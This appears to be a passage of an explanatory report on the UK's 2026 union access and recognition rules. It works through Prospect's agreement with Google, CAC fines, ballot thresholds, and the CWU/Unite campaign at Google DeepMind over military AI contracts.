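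The company should send each message on its own rather than in a wider update, and copy Prospect in on emails so the union can confirm they went out. According to Squire Patton Boggs, an employer can refuse to send material only if it believes that sending it would breach a statutory obligation or that the material falls outside the agreed purposes of access. The company would therefore have to circulate a message calling its pay rises too small, but not one organising a strike.

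Forwarding an email does not count as the week's access unless the union wants it to. Lewis Silkin called this unhelpful because unions might ask employers to send very large volumes of email. An employer could try to negotiate a limit, such as two messages a month. The union also has a reason not to send too many, since people soon ignore a sender who writes every day.

Lewis Silkin thought digital communication might have more effect than visits, because unions have few organisers. But an email is easy to delete, and a meeting lets people ask what they would get for their subscription.

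Under the Code, employers should not record online meetings, monitor who attends them, or track who opens the union's emails or clicks on links. HSF Kramer warned that employers would have to review their standard email and intranet analytics. Some office software collects this information by default, so an employer could breach the guidance without meaning to. Helen's company would need to switch off tracking for Prospect's messages and disable attendance reports for its calls. If the video system did not allow the reports to be disabled, Prospect could host the call on its own account and the company could circulate the link.

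Employers do not have to make "significant, structural, technological or operational changes" solely to provide access. Changing a software setting would hardly qualify.

Security badges raise a similar problem, because a badge reader on the meeting-room door would give the company a list of everyone who went in. The guidance on tracking concerns digital access, but the model term on privacy is probably broad enough to cover door records too. The company could avoid the problem by offering a room without a reader.

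### How access goes wrong

An employer that refuses every visit is plainly in breach, but it is harder to prove that an employer has kept most of its staff away from the union while formally complying with the agreement.

Attendance figures for the building can show whether meetings are badly timed. If Prospect's last six meetings at Helen's company all took place on Fridays, with 60 people in the office, the company has provided weekly access but kept the organiser from most of the staff. One badly chosen date proves little, but six in a row would be hard to explain. Prospect needs only daily totals to show the pattern, not anyone's name. HSF Kramer reported that unions may ask for information such as workers' locations before making a request, and that employers should respond constructively.

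If Google buries Prospect's invitation in a longer message to staff, the union can detect this more easily because it should receive a copy. Google would be ignoring the guidance if, for example, it made the invitation the ninth item in a staff newsletter. The copy also shows when the email was sent, which matters if staff received the invitation only an hour before the meeting.

**Monitoring** is the hardest problem for a union to spot, because the company controls the logs. Possible signs include a recording notice on a video call, links that pass through a tracking address, or a manager who mentions who was at the meeting. If Prospect complains, the CAC can ask the company for documents and draw an adverse inference if the company doesn't comply with a reasonable request.

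**Visitor rules** can be sensible precautions, but they can also obstruct access. The organiser should expect to sign in at reception, show identification and complete a safety induction. The company would find it difficult to defend a rule that made the organiser repeat a two-hour induction before every visit. The government originally proposed making compliance with the employer's visitor policy a model term, but it is now only a factor that the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) must consider. The company cannot assume that a rule is reasonable just because it applies to every other visitor.

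Confidentiality agreements are likely to cause disputes at technology companies, some of which ask every visitor to sign one. Lewis Silkin said it was unclear whether an employer could require union officials to sign one. That may depend on the wording. An agreement not to reveal product plans seen on a screen would do the union little harm, but one covering everything the organiser heard in the building could stop Prospect from using what staff said about their pay. The company could reduce the need for either kind of agreement by holding the meeting near reception.

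An employer's landlord may also block access. If Helen's company rents two floors and the building's owner runs the front desk, the guards might turn the organiser away even though the company has agreed to the visit. The company must take reasonable steps to arrange entry, and Prospect can bring a complaint against the owner.

### Complaints, orders and fines

Either side can complain to the CAC that the other has breached a statutory access agreement. An employer could complain about an organiser who ignored safety instructions, for example. The two sides should first try to resolve the matter promptly themselves, but any complaint must reach the CAC within three months of the breach.

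Suppose Helen's company cancels the meeting on Tuesday 9 March 2027 without a good reason and offers no other date. Prospect has until 8 June to complain. If the CAC upholds the complaint on 5 May, it can change the agreement or order the company to take steps such as holding a replacement meeting and reserving a room every Tuesday. It cannot yet impose a fine. The table shows what could happen if the company kept breaching the agreement and the CAC upheld each complaint.

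| Breach | Example date | What the CAC can do |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 2027 | Declare a breach, change the agreement, order compliance |
| Second | September 2027 | Fine of up to £75,000 |
| Third | November 2027 | Fine of up to £150,000 |
| Each further breach | From January 2028 | Fine of up to £500,000 |

Under the Act, the CAC can impose a fine only after it has upheld an earlier complaint, so an employer may face little more than legal fees and lost management time for a first breach. Squire Patton Boggs, however, described £75,000 as the limit for a first breach.

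A later breach can lead to a fine even if it is of a different kind from the first. For example, the company could be fined for tracking Prospect's emails in September after cancelling a meeting in March. The later breach must normally happen within 12 months of the CAC's original declaration, which in this example means by 4 May 2028. The Act has no such time limit for disobeying a compliance order, so a union has good reason to ask for an order as well as a declaration.

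The sums in the table are maximums. HSF Kramer said the penalty should be proportionate, with the highest fines for deliberate obstruction and little or nothing for minor breaches. A government statement published by UK Parliament listed the size and resources of the party at fault among the factors in setting the fine. That party can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which can cancel or reduce the fine but not raise it. The money goes to the government, so neither Prospect nor Helen would receive any of it.

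Employers with many sites risk larger total penalties. Harman and colleagues described an example from the Code in which an employer breaches one agreement at five of its 100 workplaces. The union may bring five complaints, and the CAC may issue five penalties that together exceed £500,000. If the CAC had already upheld an earlier complaint and treated these as five successive breaches, the maximum penalties would total £1.725 million.

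The government raised its original figures to deter employers from treating fines as an acceptable cost. This should work on a company of Helen's size, but even £1.725 million would be trivial for Google. The Act let ministers base the maximum on worldwide turnover, but they chose fixed sums. If its agreement with Prospect is statutory, Google would probably worry more about the publicity from a ruling against it than about the fine.

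None of these powers apply to a voluntary agreement. Before making a statutory request, Prospect could complain to senior managers, ask Acas to help, go to the press, or use any disputes procedure in the agreement. If it did make a request, a determined employer could refuse access until the CAC had ruled three times: once to impose access, once to uphold a first complaint, and once to impose a fine.

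From 1 January 2027, employers must give workers a written statement of union rights that identifies any statutory access agreements, according to *Statement of Trade Union rights* (McDonald, 2026). Google's statement could therefore show workers whether its deal with Prospect is statutory. New starters may be among the first to find out, because employers have to provide the statement with the written particulars of a new job.

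### The dispute over cost and disruption

About four-fifths of the responses to the consultation on the Code came from employers and business bodies. Todd (2026), a trade union lawyer at Thompsons, counted responses from 609 employers, 29 business bodies, and 14 unions and staff associations, and the Department for Business and Trade put the total at just over 793. The final Code was nevertheless closer to the unions' position on several points, including managers' attendance and the tracking of emails.

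The CIPD called the proposals a "potential seismic shift" for businesses not used to dealing with unions. It accepted that a collective voice for staff could benefit employers, but said the right could have far-reaching implications for their operations and would take resources to manage. Make UK (2026) called the right a "fundamental shift" in employee relations.

Squire Patton Boggs reported that several employers' groups considered weekly access disruptive and excessive, with no clear benefit to workers. Harman and colleagues were concerned that the Code did not address harassment by visiting officials, even though employers must take all reasonable steps to prevent harassment of their staff.

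The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation that includes most large British unions, argued the opposite on the day the right took effect. In *Union access means better workplaces* (2026), Paul Nowak recalled being stuck outside as a union organiser and said that too many workers had faced unfair barriers to finding out about unions. He also argued that unionised workplaces have lower staff turnover, better communication and a stronger culture of training, and named Airbus, Rolls-Royce and Tesco among the successful companies that work with unions.

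The examples are limited evidence for access because these companies recognise unions, which goes much further than letting an organiser book a room. Successful companies may also find it easier to maintain good relations with a union. Nowak's point about barriers is more persuasive because it concerns access itself.

The government's impact assessment predicted a limited cost to employers. According to HSF Kramer, the government thought agreements were unlikely, on average, to involve ten or more meetings per worker in paid time. It expected only a small proportion of employers to be affected each year, mainly larger private companies, and thought unions would still prefer voluntary agreements.

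The working time Helen's company would lose depends on attendance and can be roughly estimated. Suppose Prospect holds 50 meetings a year, each lasting 45 minutes, and a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year. If all 600 staff went to every meeting, the company would lose 22,500 hours, the work of nearly 14 full-time employees. If everyone went to ten meetings, it would lose the work of about three. If 40 people went to each meeting, which seems more realistic, it would lose the work of slightly less than one.

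Weekly access could therefore be expensive, as employers say, but only if far more people attend than the government expects. Such high attendance would be strong evidence that workers saw some benefit in the meetings. The calculation leaves out the time managers spend negotiating terms, arranging cover and taking legal advice, which would be a greater burden for a company with 30 staff than for one with 600.

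The government's promised six-month review is due by the end of April 2027, with a consultation on possible changes in early spring. Ministers will probably know by then how many requests unions have made and how employers have responded. They will have much less evidence on enforcement, because a dispute over a request made in early November might not reach the CAC until January, and a fine requires a further breach after the CAC has upheld a complaint. So ministers may have to decide whether to change the penalties before the CAC has imposed any.

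## How access can lead to recognition

Prospect can use its sessions at Google to recruit members, but Google will have to bargain with the union only if it recognises Prospect voluntarily or the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) orders recognition. Google can recognise Prospect however few members the union has. If Google refuses, Prospect will need enough members to apply to the CAC and enough support to win.

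### Prospect's claim at Nokia

In 2026 Prospect wrote to Nokia, the telecoms equipment maker, to claim recognition, and won a vote on it the same year. Nokia employed 810 people in the UK, far fewer than Google, but Prospect would follow the same steps at Google.

Prospect's first step at Nokia was to recruit members. It counted 122 when it applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, according to the committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026).

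The union also had to choose a bargaining unit. It proposed all staff with UK contracts up to job grade JG12, including those at offices in Reading, Bristol and Cambridge and those working from home. The unit covered 755 people and left out only 55, presumably the most senior.

Prospect asked Nokia for recognition on 27 March, and Nokia refused on 7 April. Nokia said that it respected employees' right to choose union representation but wanted the statutory process to settle the matter, and that it would meanwhile keep talking to staff through its existing internal channels. Google mentioned its own internal employee groups when it explained the access agreement, so it might well respond similarly if Prospect asks for recognition.

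If an employer is willing to talk, the two sides have 20 working days to negotiate and can agree to take longer, and Acas can help them. Reuters reported that Google's offer of conciliation in May delayed a possible statutory claim by the CWU and Unite. Nokia did not propose involving Acas, and Prospect applied to the CAC on 15 April, eight days after the refusal.

Nokia disputed Prospect's membership figure, so the CAC's case manager checked it. Nokia supplied a list of everyone in the unit, and Prospect supplied a list of its paid-up members. Neither side saw the other's list, so Nokia did not find out who had joined. The case manager found 116 members among 757 workers, or 15.3%. Six names on Prospect's list did not count, and a union that applies with barely enough members could fail because of a discrepancy of that size.

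The CAC accepted the claim on 15 May, and a postal ballot opened on 14 September. In its appeal for yes votes, Prospect (2026) argued that many Nokia employees elsewhere in Europe already had unions negotiating their pay. It promised that elected Nokia colleagues would represent staff in the talks, and that Prospect members would vote on any deal. The deal would also bind non-members, who could not vote on it, so they would still have a reason to join after recognition.

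On 12 October, 28 weeks after its first letter to the company, Prospect announced that the staff had voted to recognise it. The announcement on its page for technology workers does not include a vote count.

After a vote like this, the union and the employer have to agree a method of bargaining, including when pay talks begin and who attends. If they can't agree, the Central Arbitration Committee can decide the method, but it had to do so only once in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report* (2025).

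### Which tests have applied since April 2026

Prospect applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) nine days after the rules became easier for unions. The CAC's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) sets out two main changes, which took effect on 6 April. A union no longer has to show likely majority support when it applies, and it needs only a simple majority in a ballot. The table compares the old tests with the current ones.

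| Test | Before 6 April 2026 | Since 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Union members in the unit when the union applies | At least 10% | At least 10% |
| Wider support when the union applies | A majority of the unit likely to favour recognition | No test |
| Result of a ballot | A majority of votes cast, and yes votes from at least 40% of the unit | A majority of votes cast |

The old test of likely support was a serious obstacle for a union with modest membership. A majority of the Nokia unit would have been 379 people. Even if all 116 members wanted recognition, Prospect would have needed a petition or similar evidence that another 263 people were likely to want it too. Under the new rules, it could apply first and persuade those people before the ballot.

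The membership threshold is still 10%. The Act lets ministers set it anywhere from 2% to 10%, but the law firm Osborne Clarke explained that the government will consult first and that 10% applies until ministers make new regulations. Thompsons Solicitors' *Trade Union Recognition* also describes the lower threshold as a matter for future legislation.

Lewis Silkin wrote that, from 6 April 2026, a union might win recognition with as little as 2% membership. That was wrong, or at least premature, because the CAC applied the 10% test to Nokia in May. A lower threshold would make it easier to start a claim, but the union would still have to win the ballot.

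Two further changes make it harder for an employer to defeat a claim. One, listed in the *Employment Rights Act Policy explainer* (2026) from the Institute of Directors (IoD), stops an employer from blocking an independent union by recognising one that is not independent. According to Lewis Silkin, which expected the second change in April, anyone who starts work after the CAC receives the application does not count towards the unit and cannot vote, so an employer cannot dilute the union's support by hiring hundreds of people while the case is under way.

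This second change has a drawback at a company that hires quickly. If a case lasts six months, people hired during that time cannot vote on whether a union should negotiate for them.

### A ballot in a unit of 6,000

Suppose Prospect sought recognition for a unit of 6,000 people, close to the estimated size of Google's UK workforce without DeepMind. It would need 600 members to apply. If ministers cut the threshold to 2%, it would need 120.

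Access could help Prospect find those 600 members, but perhaps not quickly. If it held weekly sessions and five people joined at each, it would need 120 sessions, or more than two years. An access agreement imposed by the CAC would have expired by then. If ten people joined at each session, Prospect would need 60 weeks. Any members it already has at Google, and any who joined after reading an email, would shorten the campaign, while members who left the company would lengthen it.

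Now suppose the CAC orders a ballot and half the unit, 3,000 people, votes. Prospect would win with 1,501 votes. Under the old rule, it would also have needed yes votes from 40% of the whole unit, or 2,400 people, which is 80% of those voting.

| Yes votes | No votes | Result now | Result before 6 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1,600 | Union loses | Union loses |
| 1,501 | 1,499 | Union wins | Union loses |
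| 2,000 | 1,000 | Union wins | Union loses |
| 2,400 | 600 | Union wins | Union wins |

Under the old rule, a union could win two-thirds of the votes and still lose. The 3,000 people who didn't vote had the same effect on the 40% test as people who voted no.

The difference between the two rules shrinks as turnout rises. If about 4,800 of the 6,000 people voted, any majority would also be at least 40% of the unit, so both rules would give the same result.

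Half is probably a low estimate of turnout. In one 2025 case, 11 of 15 workers voted and ten of them supported the union, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision*. Prospect lost a much larger ballot in January 2022, when 218 people voted against recognition. The percentages in the committee's *Recognition Decision* on that case imply that 86 voted in favour and that about two-thirds of the unit took part. If 70% of the invented unit voted, Prospect would now need 2,101 votes, just over half of those cast. Before the change, it would have needed 2,400, or 57%. The change would therefore help the union much less than it would if only half the unit voted.

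The new rule also gives employers a reason to campaign differently. Lewis Silkin warned them that they could no longer rely on apathy and low turnout. If Google opposed recognition, it would need staff who agreed with it to vote, whereas before April it would have benefited from staff not voting.

Employers can object that 1,501 people, a quarter of the unit, could decide who negotiates for all 6,000. Lewis Silkin described this as the power of a "determined minority". The objection has some force, but the other 4,499 people could vote too, and the old rule assumed that anyone who did not vote was content without a union. A more practical problem for Prospect is that a narrow win on a low turnout might not give it much bargaining power because, as Lewis Silkin observed, a union with few members can do little to disrupt an employer by striking.

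Prospect could avoid a ballot if more than half the unit joined, which would mean 3,001 members. The CAC can then declare the union recognised unless there is a reason to hold a vote, such as a belief that one would be good for industrial relations. In the year to March 2025, 15 unions won recognition without a ballot, and the CAC held 11 ballots.

A union that loses a ballot generally has to wait three years before it can apply again for much the same unit. Prospect would therefore take a considerable risk if it applied as soon as it had 600 members. If half the unit voted and every member voted yes, Prospect would still need at least 901 yes votes from non-members.

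### Choosing a smaller unit

The bargaining unit doesn't have to cover the whole company. The table shows how the numbers fall in smaller units, again assuming that half the people in each one vote.

| Workers in the invented unit | Members needed to apply | Yes votes needed now | Yes votes needed before 6 April 2026 | Members needed to avoid a ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 600 | 1,501 | 2,400 | 3,001 |
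| 1,500 | 150 | 376 | 600 | 751 |
| 300 | 30 | 76 | 120 | 151 |

A smaller unit helps most when many of a union's members work in the same part of the company. Suppose Prospect had 120 members among the 6,000, with 60 of them in one department of 300. It could not apply for recognition across the whole workforce with 2% membership, but it would have 20% in the department. Recognition there would not directly help the other 5,700 people.

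Prospect has used a narrow bargaining unit before. Its claim at Prime Focus Technologies covered only the UK staff who worked solely on a contract for the broadcaster Channel 4, according to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC)'s *Recognition Decision* (2026). Prospect applied on 2 October 2025, and the CAC declared it recognised without a ballot on 11 February 2026.

A union can still lose in a small unit, where a few people can decide the result. In October 2024, Prospect lost a recognition ballot in a unit of 11 by six votes to two, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* in that case.

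A union also cannot decide on its own to bargain only for the group where it has members. If the employer disagrees with the proposed bargaining unit, the CAC decides. The 1992 Act requires it to consider whether the unit is compatible with effective management and to take account of the desirability of avoiding small, fragmented units. Google might argue that it sets pay for the whole company and could not sensibly negotiate with one department. In the year to March 2025, the CAC decided eight disputes of this kind and accepted the union's proposal in six.

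If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) changes the bargaining unit, the union may have to pass the 10% membership test again. The CAC's *Validity Decision* in a July 2026 case reported 21 members, or 34% of the unit, well above the threshold. But a union with 60 members in a department of 300 would fall from 20% to about 9% if the CAC decided that the right unit was a division of 700.

### The CWU's claim at Apple in Cambridge

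The CWU had trouble with both the bargaining unit and access when it sought recognition at Apple's shop in Cambridge. It applied on 15 May 2025, under the old rules, for permanent staff other than managers and flexible working employees. The CAC accepted the application on 6 June, but in August it chose a different unit from the one the union had proposed.

The CAC announced in September that there would be a secret ballot. The CWU and Apple then disagreed about how the union could talk to staff beforehand, and a panel did not settle the question until 26 January 2026. By then the claim had lasted more than 36 weeks and voting had not begun. Cases that went to a ballot in 2024/25 took 28 weeks on average from start to finish.

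Apple and the CWU both accepted that the union could hold two paid meetings of up to 30 minutes, one on a Saturday and one on a Sunday. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Access Decision* (2026), the CWU wanted the meetings to be compulsory and held during trading hours. Apple objected that 41% of the week's customers came at the weekend. It estimated that the meetings would reduce the repair desk's staff availability for customers by roughly a fifth that day.

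The panel largely agreed with Apple. It set the meetings for 8.15am on Saturday and 10.15am on Sunday, before shifts began, and made attendance voluntary. Staff could also ask the union questions in 15-minute sessions during their breaks or outside their shifts, with pay or time off in return. The panel let a union member send two emails to colleagues but did not let the union use the group chat in the shop's scheduling app.

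Google would find it harder to use Apple's argument, because most office staff can leave their desks for half an hour and finish their work later, whereas a shop has to keep enough people on the floor to serve customers.

The CWU would also have had far more time with staff under the current rules, which allow a meeting every five working days during a claim. If those rules had covered Apple from the day the CWU applied, the union could have held about 35 meetings by the time the panel ruled on its two meetings. Employers should now also allow union material on the staff intranet (Chapman, 2026, *Employment Rights Act*).

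According to Lewis Silkin, the ban on unfair practices now applies once the CAC accepts a claim, whereas previously it began only after the CAC had ordered a ballot. Chapman noted that ordinary management, such as performance reviews and legitimate changes to shifts, will not generally count as unfair unless the employer intends to disrupt the recognition process.

### The GMB's narrow defeat at Amazon

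The GMB, another large British union, lost a recognition ballot at Amazon's Coventry site in 2024 with 49.5% of the vote. More than 3,000 people were expected to take part, according to STV News' *Amazon workers bid for union recognition fails to reach majority*. If exactly 3,000 had voted, 16 people switching from no to yes would have given the GMB a majority.

The 40% rule was still in force, but the union lost because it did not win a majority of the votes, so it would lose with the same result today.

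The new rule on later hires might have helped the GMB more than the simple majority rule, because the vote was so close that even a small change in who could take part might have changed the result. Lewis Silkin thought ministers had probably introduced the rule on later hires because unions had criticised tactics allegedly used to defeat a recent high-profile claim. The firm did not name the employer, but it may well have meant Amazon.

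Amazon is also a useful comparison for Google because the GMB won nearly half the votes at a very large workplace before unions had a general right of access. More time with staff might have won the union the few extra votes it needed, but Amazon could also have used that time to argue against recognition.

### Whether access increases membership

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the new right of access, and evidence from earlier cases is mixed. Prospect had recruited 15% of the Nokia unit before the right existed, so a union can reach the threshold without it. But Prospect lost a 2022 ballot heavily, even though the law already entitled unions to meet workers beforehand. That access was brief and came late, so months of regular visits might work better.

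The CAC's caseload is not much help either. The CAC received 63 recognition applications in the year to March 2025, down from 81 the year before, and said it could not explain for certain why the numbers fluctuated. The figures exclude employers that recognised a union without an application to the CAC, and they predate both the easier tests and the new right of access.

Claims to the CAC seem to have jumped in the spring of 2026, judging by their case numbers. Prospect's claim against Prime Focus Technologies, made on 2 October 2025, was number 1498, and its claim against Nokia, made on 15 April 2026, was number 1536. The case with 21 union members was number 1567 and dated from 8 May. If the CAC numbers claims in the order it receives them, the rate rose from about one every five days to more than one a day.

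This increase came almost six months before the new right of access, so access cannot have caused it. The easier tests are a much more likely explanation. Some unions had probably held back claims until April, so the rate may have fallen again once the CAC had received them. Anyone who compares recognition claims before and after October 2026 will have to allow for the April changes, or they could easily attribute the effects of the new tests to access.

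Unions have room to grow, but membership statistics don't show whether access will help them do it. A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar UK union recognition gets easier* puts union membership at around 12% of private-sector workers and coverage by collective agreements at around 20%. Even if every member were covered, about two in five covered workers would not be members. Many people evidently don't join a union that already negotiates for them, so a visit from a union that doesn't yet negotiate for them may persuade only a few.

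Countries that have had access rights for longer could provide better evidence. New Zealand, for example, has given unions a right to enter workplaces since 2000. But it introduced that right along with other changes to bargaining law, so a later change in membership would not by itself show the effect of access.

Researchers in Britain will face a similar problem, because unions choose where to ask for access. Lewis Silkin expected unions to start with businesses where they were already running campaigns. Membership might have grown at those businesses anyway, so comparing them with workplaces that no union has visited would make access look more effective than it is. It would be fairer to compare two similar employers where a union was already campaigning but, because it was short of staff, visited one a year before the other.

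Lewis Silkin also doubted that unions have enough officials to make wide use of the right, which is a good reason to expect slow growth across the economy. A shortage of officials would matter less at Google, where one organiser could reach thousands of people by visiting a handful of offices. Prospect could send someone to King's Cross every week if it made Google a priority, but would find it much harder to do the same at 200 software companies the size of Helen's.

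Even with more organisers, unions would face other obstacles. Lewis Silkin argued that unions have struggled for 45 years to adapt to changes in work, and will have to persuade new generations of workers that unions can deliver on workers' main concerns. The firm also expected unions with access to the same workplace to compete for each other's members. If 100 Google staff switched to Prospect from another union, Prospect would be 100 members closer to a recognition claim, but total union membership at Google would stay the same.

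## Why Google DeepMind staff are on a separate path

The CWU and Unite launched a joint campaign for recognition at Google in the UK more than two years before Prospect announced its access agreement. Their current claim covers staff at Google DeepMind, and they took it to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) on 12 November 2026, ten days after Prospect's announcement. The DeepMind campaign began with a dispute over military work.

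### The dispute over military work

In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its ethics guidelines' pledge not to use AI for purposes such as developing weapons. The push to unionise DeepMind started then, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). One employee told WIRED that when they joined, the company had "made a big deal about the principles, the red lines".

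The staff behind the campaign object in particular to Google's agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. Steinhorn reported that much of the drive came from concern about Israel's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza, but one member joined because AI can strengthen authoritarian governments more generally. According to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), the Pentagon announced further agreements in the spring, about a week before the DeepMind staff asked for recognition.

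Google defended its government work in April, when spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times that the company was proud to be among the firms supporting national security. She said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This limit is much weaker than the old pledge because it allows work on weapons as long as people oversee them.

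Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who took part in the union campaign, resigned over this question. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori left because of current military contracts, not speculative fears about an AI apocalypse. According to Steinhorn, Liguori was concerned that the contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. Crider's statement and Liguori's account are hard to reconcile, but neither includes quoted contract terms.

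The campaign's three demands about this work would affect Google very differently. The CWU said in May that the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. In a later statement, it listed a right for employees to refuse certain projects on moral grounds and an independent body to oversee ethics. If Google granted only the right of refusal, it could keep every contract and assign the work to people willing to do it.

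### The 98% vote

The CWU announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek voluntary recognition. Only DeepMind employees in the union's branch for technology workers, United Tech and Allied Workers, took part. Stan wrote that DeepMind researchers "voted to unionise" in April, but the CWU dated the vote to early May.

The CWU did not publish the turnout or the number of members entitled to vote, so the 98% result could represent 50 votes or 500. It shows that union members agreed with each other, but it is weak evidence of what other staff think. Fortune reported that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees generally, and a company spokesperson said the same.

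The vote still gave union officials a mandate to approach Google and committed the members to a public campaign. A statutory recognition ballot would be a much better test of opinion, because everyone in the bargaining unit could vote, including people who had never joined a union.

### From the request to the CAC

The CWU and Unite asked for recognition in a letter that the CWU made public on 5 May. Google DeepMind's senior leadership refused on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, in a letter to John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology.

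A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The campaign was about weapons, but the spokesperson described the request in the law's terms for statutory bargaining, so Google was refusing to negotiate even over these ordinary subjects.

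The CWU presented the reply as a success and accurately announced that the workers would "enter recognition talks", but Google had agreed only to discuss recognition. If the usual 20 working days for such talks began on 20 May, they ended on 17 June unless the two sides extended them.

The unions did not apply to the CAC until nearly five months after that date. Several meetings took place in between, but it is unclear whether both sides formally extended the talks or the unions held back their application. The delay may have helped the unions by giving them time to recruit.

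Each side blamed the other for the failed talks. Chadfield told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and passed the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as a box-ticking exercise. Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had been open with its employees and the unions.

Chadfield's complaint about who attended is fairly weak by itself, because labour relations staff handle recognition talks at many large companies. It would be stronger if those staff had no authority to agree to anything. Hewett's statement does not settle whether they had that authority, because a company can attend every meeting and answer every letter when it has already decided to refuse.

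### What the unions filed on 12 November

WIRED saw the application. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it asks the CAC to confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot, and it would cover about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles if it succeeds. These staff would gain a union that negotiates for them, although Bot Mutiny wrote that they "would qualify for union membership".

In the *CAC Part 1 Application Form* (2026), unions ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to decide whether their proposed bargaining unit is appropriate and whether most workers in it support them. But for the CAC to accept the claim, the unions need only 10% membership, or 100 people in a unit of 1,000.

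The campaign's organisers emailed all UK staff on the day of the application, urging them to take part in a ballot they expected in the coming months. A ballot is plausible, but it cannot happen until the CAC has accepted the application and the bargaining unit is settled.

Many claims succeed without a vote. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) recorded 11 ballots in the year to March 2026, compared with 16 cases where unions won recognition without a ballot and 19 where the parties reached a voluntary agreement. Either outcome is still possible at DeepMind.

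In May, the CWU predicted that a formal ballot would come "in the coming months". On 1 December, Steinhorn still described the vote as upcoming, but did not report that the CAC had accepted the unions' application or ordered a ballot. The unions had applied only 13 working days earlier, and the CAC took a month to accept Prospect's claim at Nokia.

If the DeepMind case moved at the same pace as Nokia's, the CAC would accept it around 12 December 2026, voting would open in mid-April 2027 and the result would come around 11 May. A dispute over the bargaining unit could slow it considerably, as happened in the CWU's case at Apple.

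Such a dispute is quite possible. Steinhorn put the London office at 1,200 people, so a unit of about 1,000 might leave out some 200, although both figures are approximate. DeepMind could argue that people in product-focused roles work too closely with other researchers for the company to negotiate with them separately. The CAC accepted the union's proposed bargaining unit in nine of the 13 cases it decided on this question in the year to March 2026.

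Steinhorn reported that organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 will vote, which is their own target and not a legal requirement. If 601 people voted, 301 votes could be enough to win.

### The earlier application concerning Google UK

The CWU and Unite had already been to the CAC once. Their joint organising committee began campaigning for recognition across Google's UK workforce in August 2024, according to Unite (2024), six months before Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons.

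The reasons for that campaign were more conventional. In *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, Unite cited the mass layoffs of 2023, continuing reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and the handling of discipline and grievances. It argued that staff needed a "genuinely independent collective voice", which only a union could provide in the UK.

The unions collected signatures from Google employees across the country. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and promised that Google would not learn who had signed. The unions needed the signatures to meet the old test of likely majority support, which would have meant more than 3,500 people in a unit of 7,000.

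On 21 November 2025 the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) published a page about an application from the two unions concerning Google UK Limited. The page, *CAC Outcome* (2025), listed one document, "Application Progress", and no decision. Neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union in early May 2026, so the application had not led to recognition by then.

The outcome of the first application is otherwise unclear. The unions may have withdrawn it, the CAC may have rejected it, or it may have continued for some time. The unions' new request in May suggests that the first application had ended or covered a different group, but this is an inference.

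The employer's name does not show which staff the application covered. It could have covered the whole UK workforce, as in the petition, or only part of it. That part could even have been DeepMind's staff, because the unions sent their request for those staff to Google UK the following May.

If the first claim did cover the whole company, the unions' later choice of DeepMind makes sense. They would need about 100 members to apply instead of 700, and many of the people they had to persuade worked in the same London office and were angry about the same contracts. But recognition at DeepMind would do nothing directly for the other 6,000 or so Google staff, whose worries about layoffs and performance reviews had started the wider campaign.

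### The arguments over a union at DeepMind

Supporters want a union because they think staff who object to a project one at a time have little influence over it. In their email of 12 November, the organisers asked for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". They also hope staff at other AI companies in the UK, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, will copy their approach.

Steinhorn's sources believed that DeepMind's researchers had unusual bargaining power. They are hard to replace, and the laboratory has not made layoffs for years for fear of losing them. Some sources thought the researchers should organise now, before the company could claim that automation had made them replaceable too. Liguori said that systems such as Gemini, Google's AI model, need people to maintain them and that the company could not withstand a strike, but that staff were not close to calling one.

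This account comes from Liguori and two anonymous supporters of the union, so it may exaggerate their strength. But DeepMind evidently does care what its researchers think of it. Liguori published the company's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company, and Steinhorn reported that DeepMind was now looking to change that clause in existing contracts.

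The same episode could also count against the supporters' case, because one person achieved this without a recognised union. But Liguori had to give up a job to do it. Other employees spoke to WIRED anonymously because they feared a backlash, and a union could speak publicly for people in their position.

Google maintains that it already listens to employees. In May a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "always valued constructive dialogue with employees", and Google used similar language about direct dialogue when it announced the Prospect agreement in November. Hewett said the company respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union. These statements do not explain why staff should not also have a union to negotiate for them.

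Employees told Steinhorn that management had made more specific arguments inside the company. It initially claimed that unions were undemocratic, which is hard to defend when the campaign is asking for a ballot. It now argues that a union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts the company takes. That correctly describes what the CAC can order, but an employer can agree to discuss more.

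**Staff who oppose the union** have had almost no public voice. Hewett said that DeepMind had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed", but did not say how many were opposed or why. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Steinhorn quoted an opponent. Two guesses at opponents' reasons are that some support or accept Google's defence work and do not want a union that plans to demand its end, and that others prefer to negotiate their own pay.

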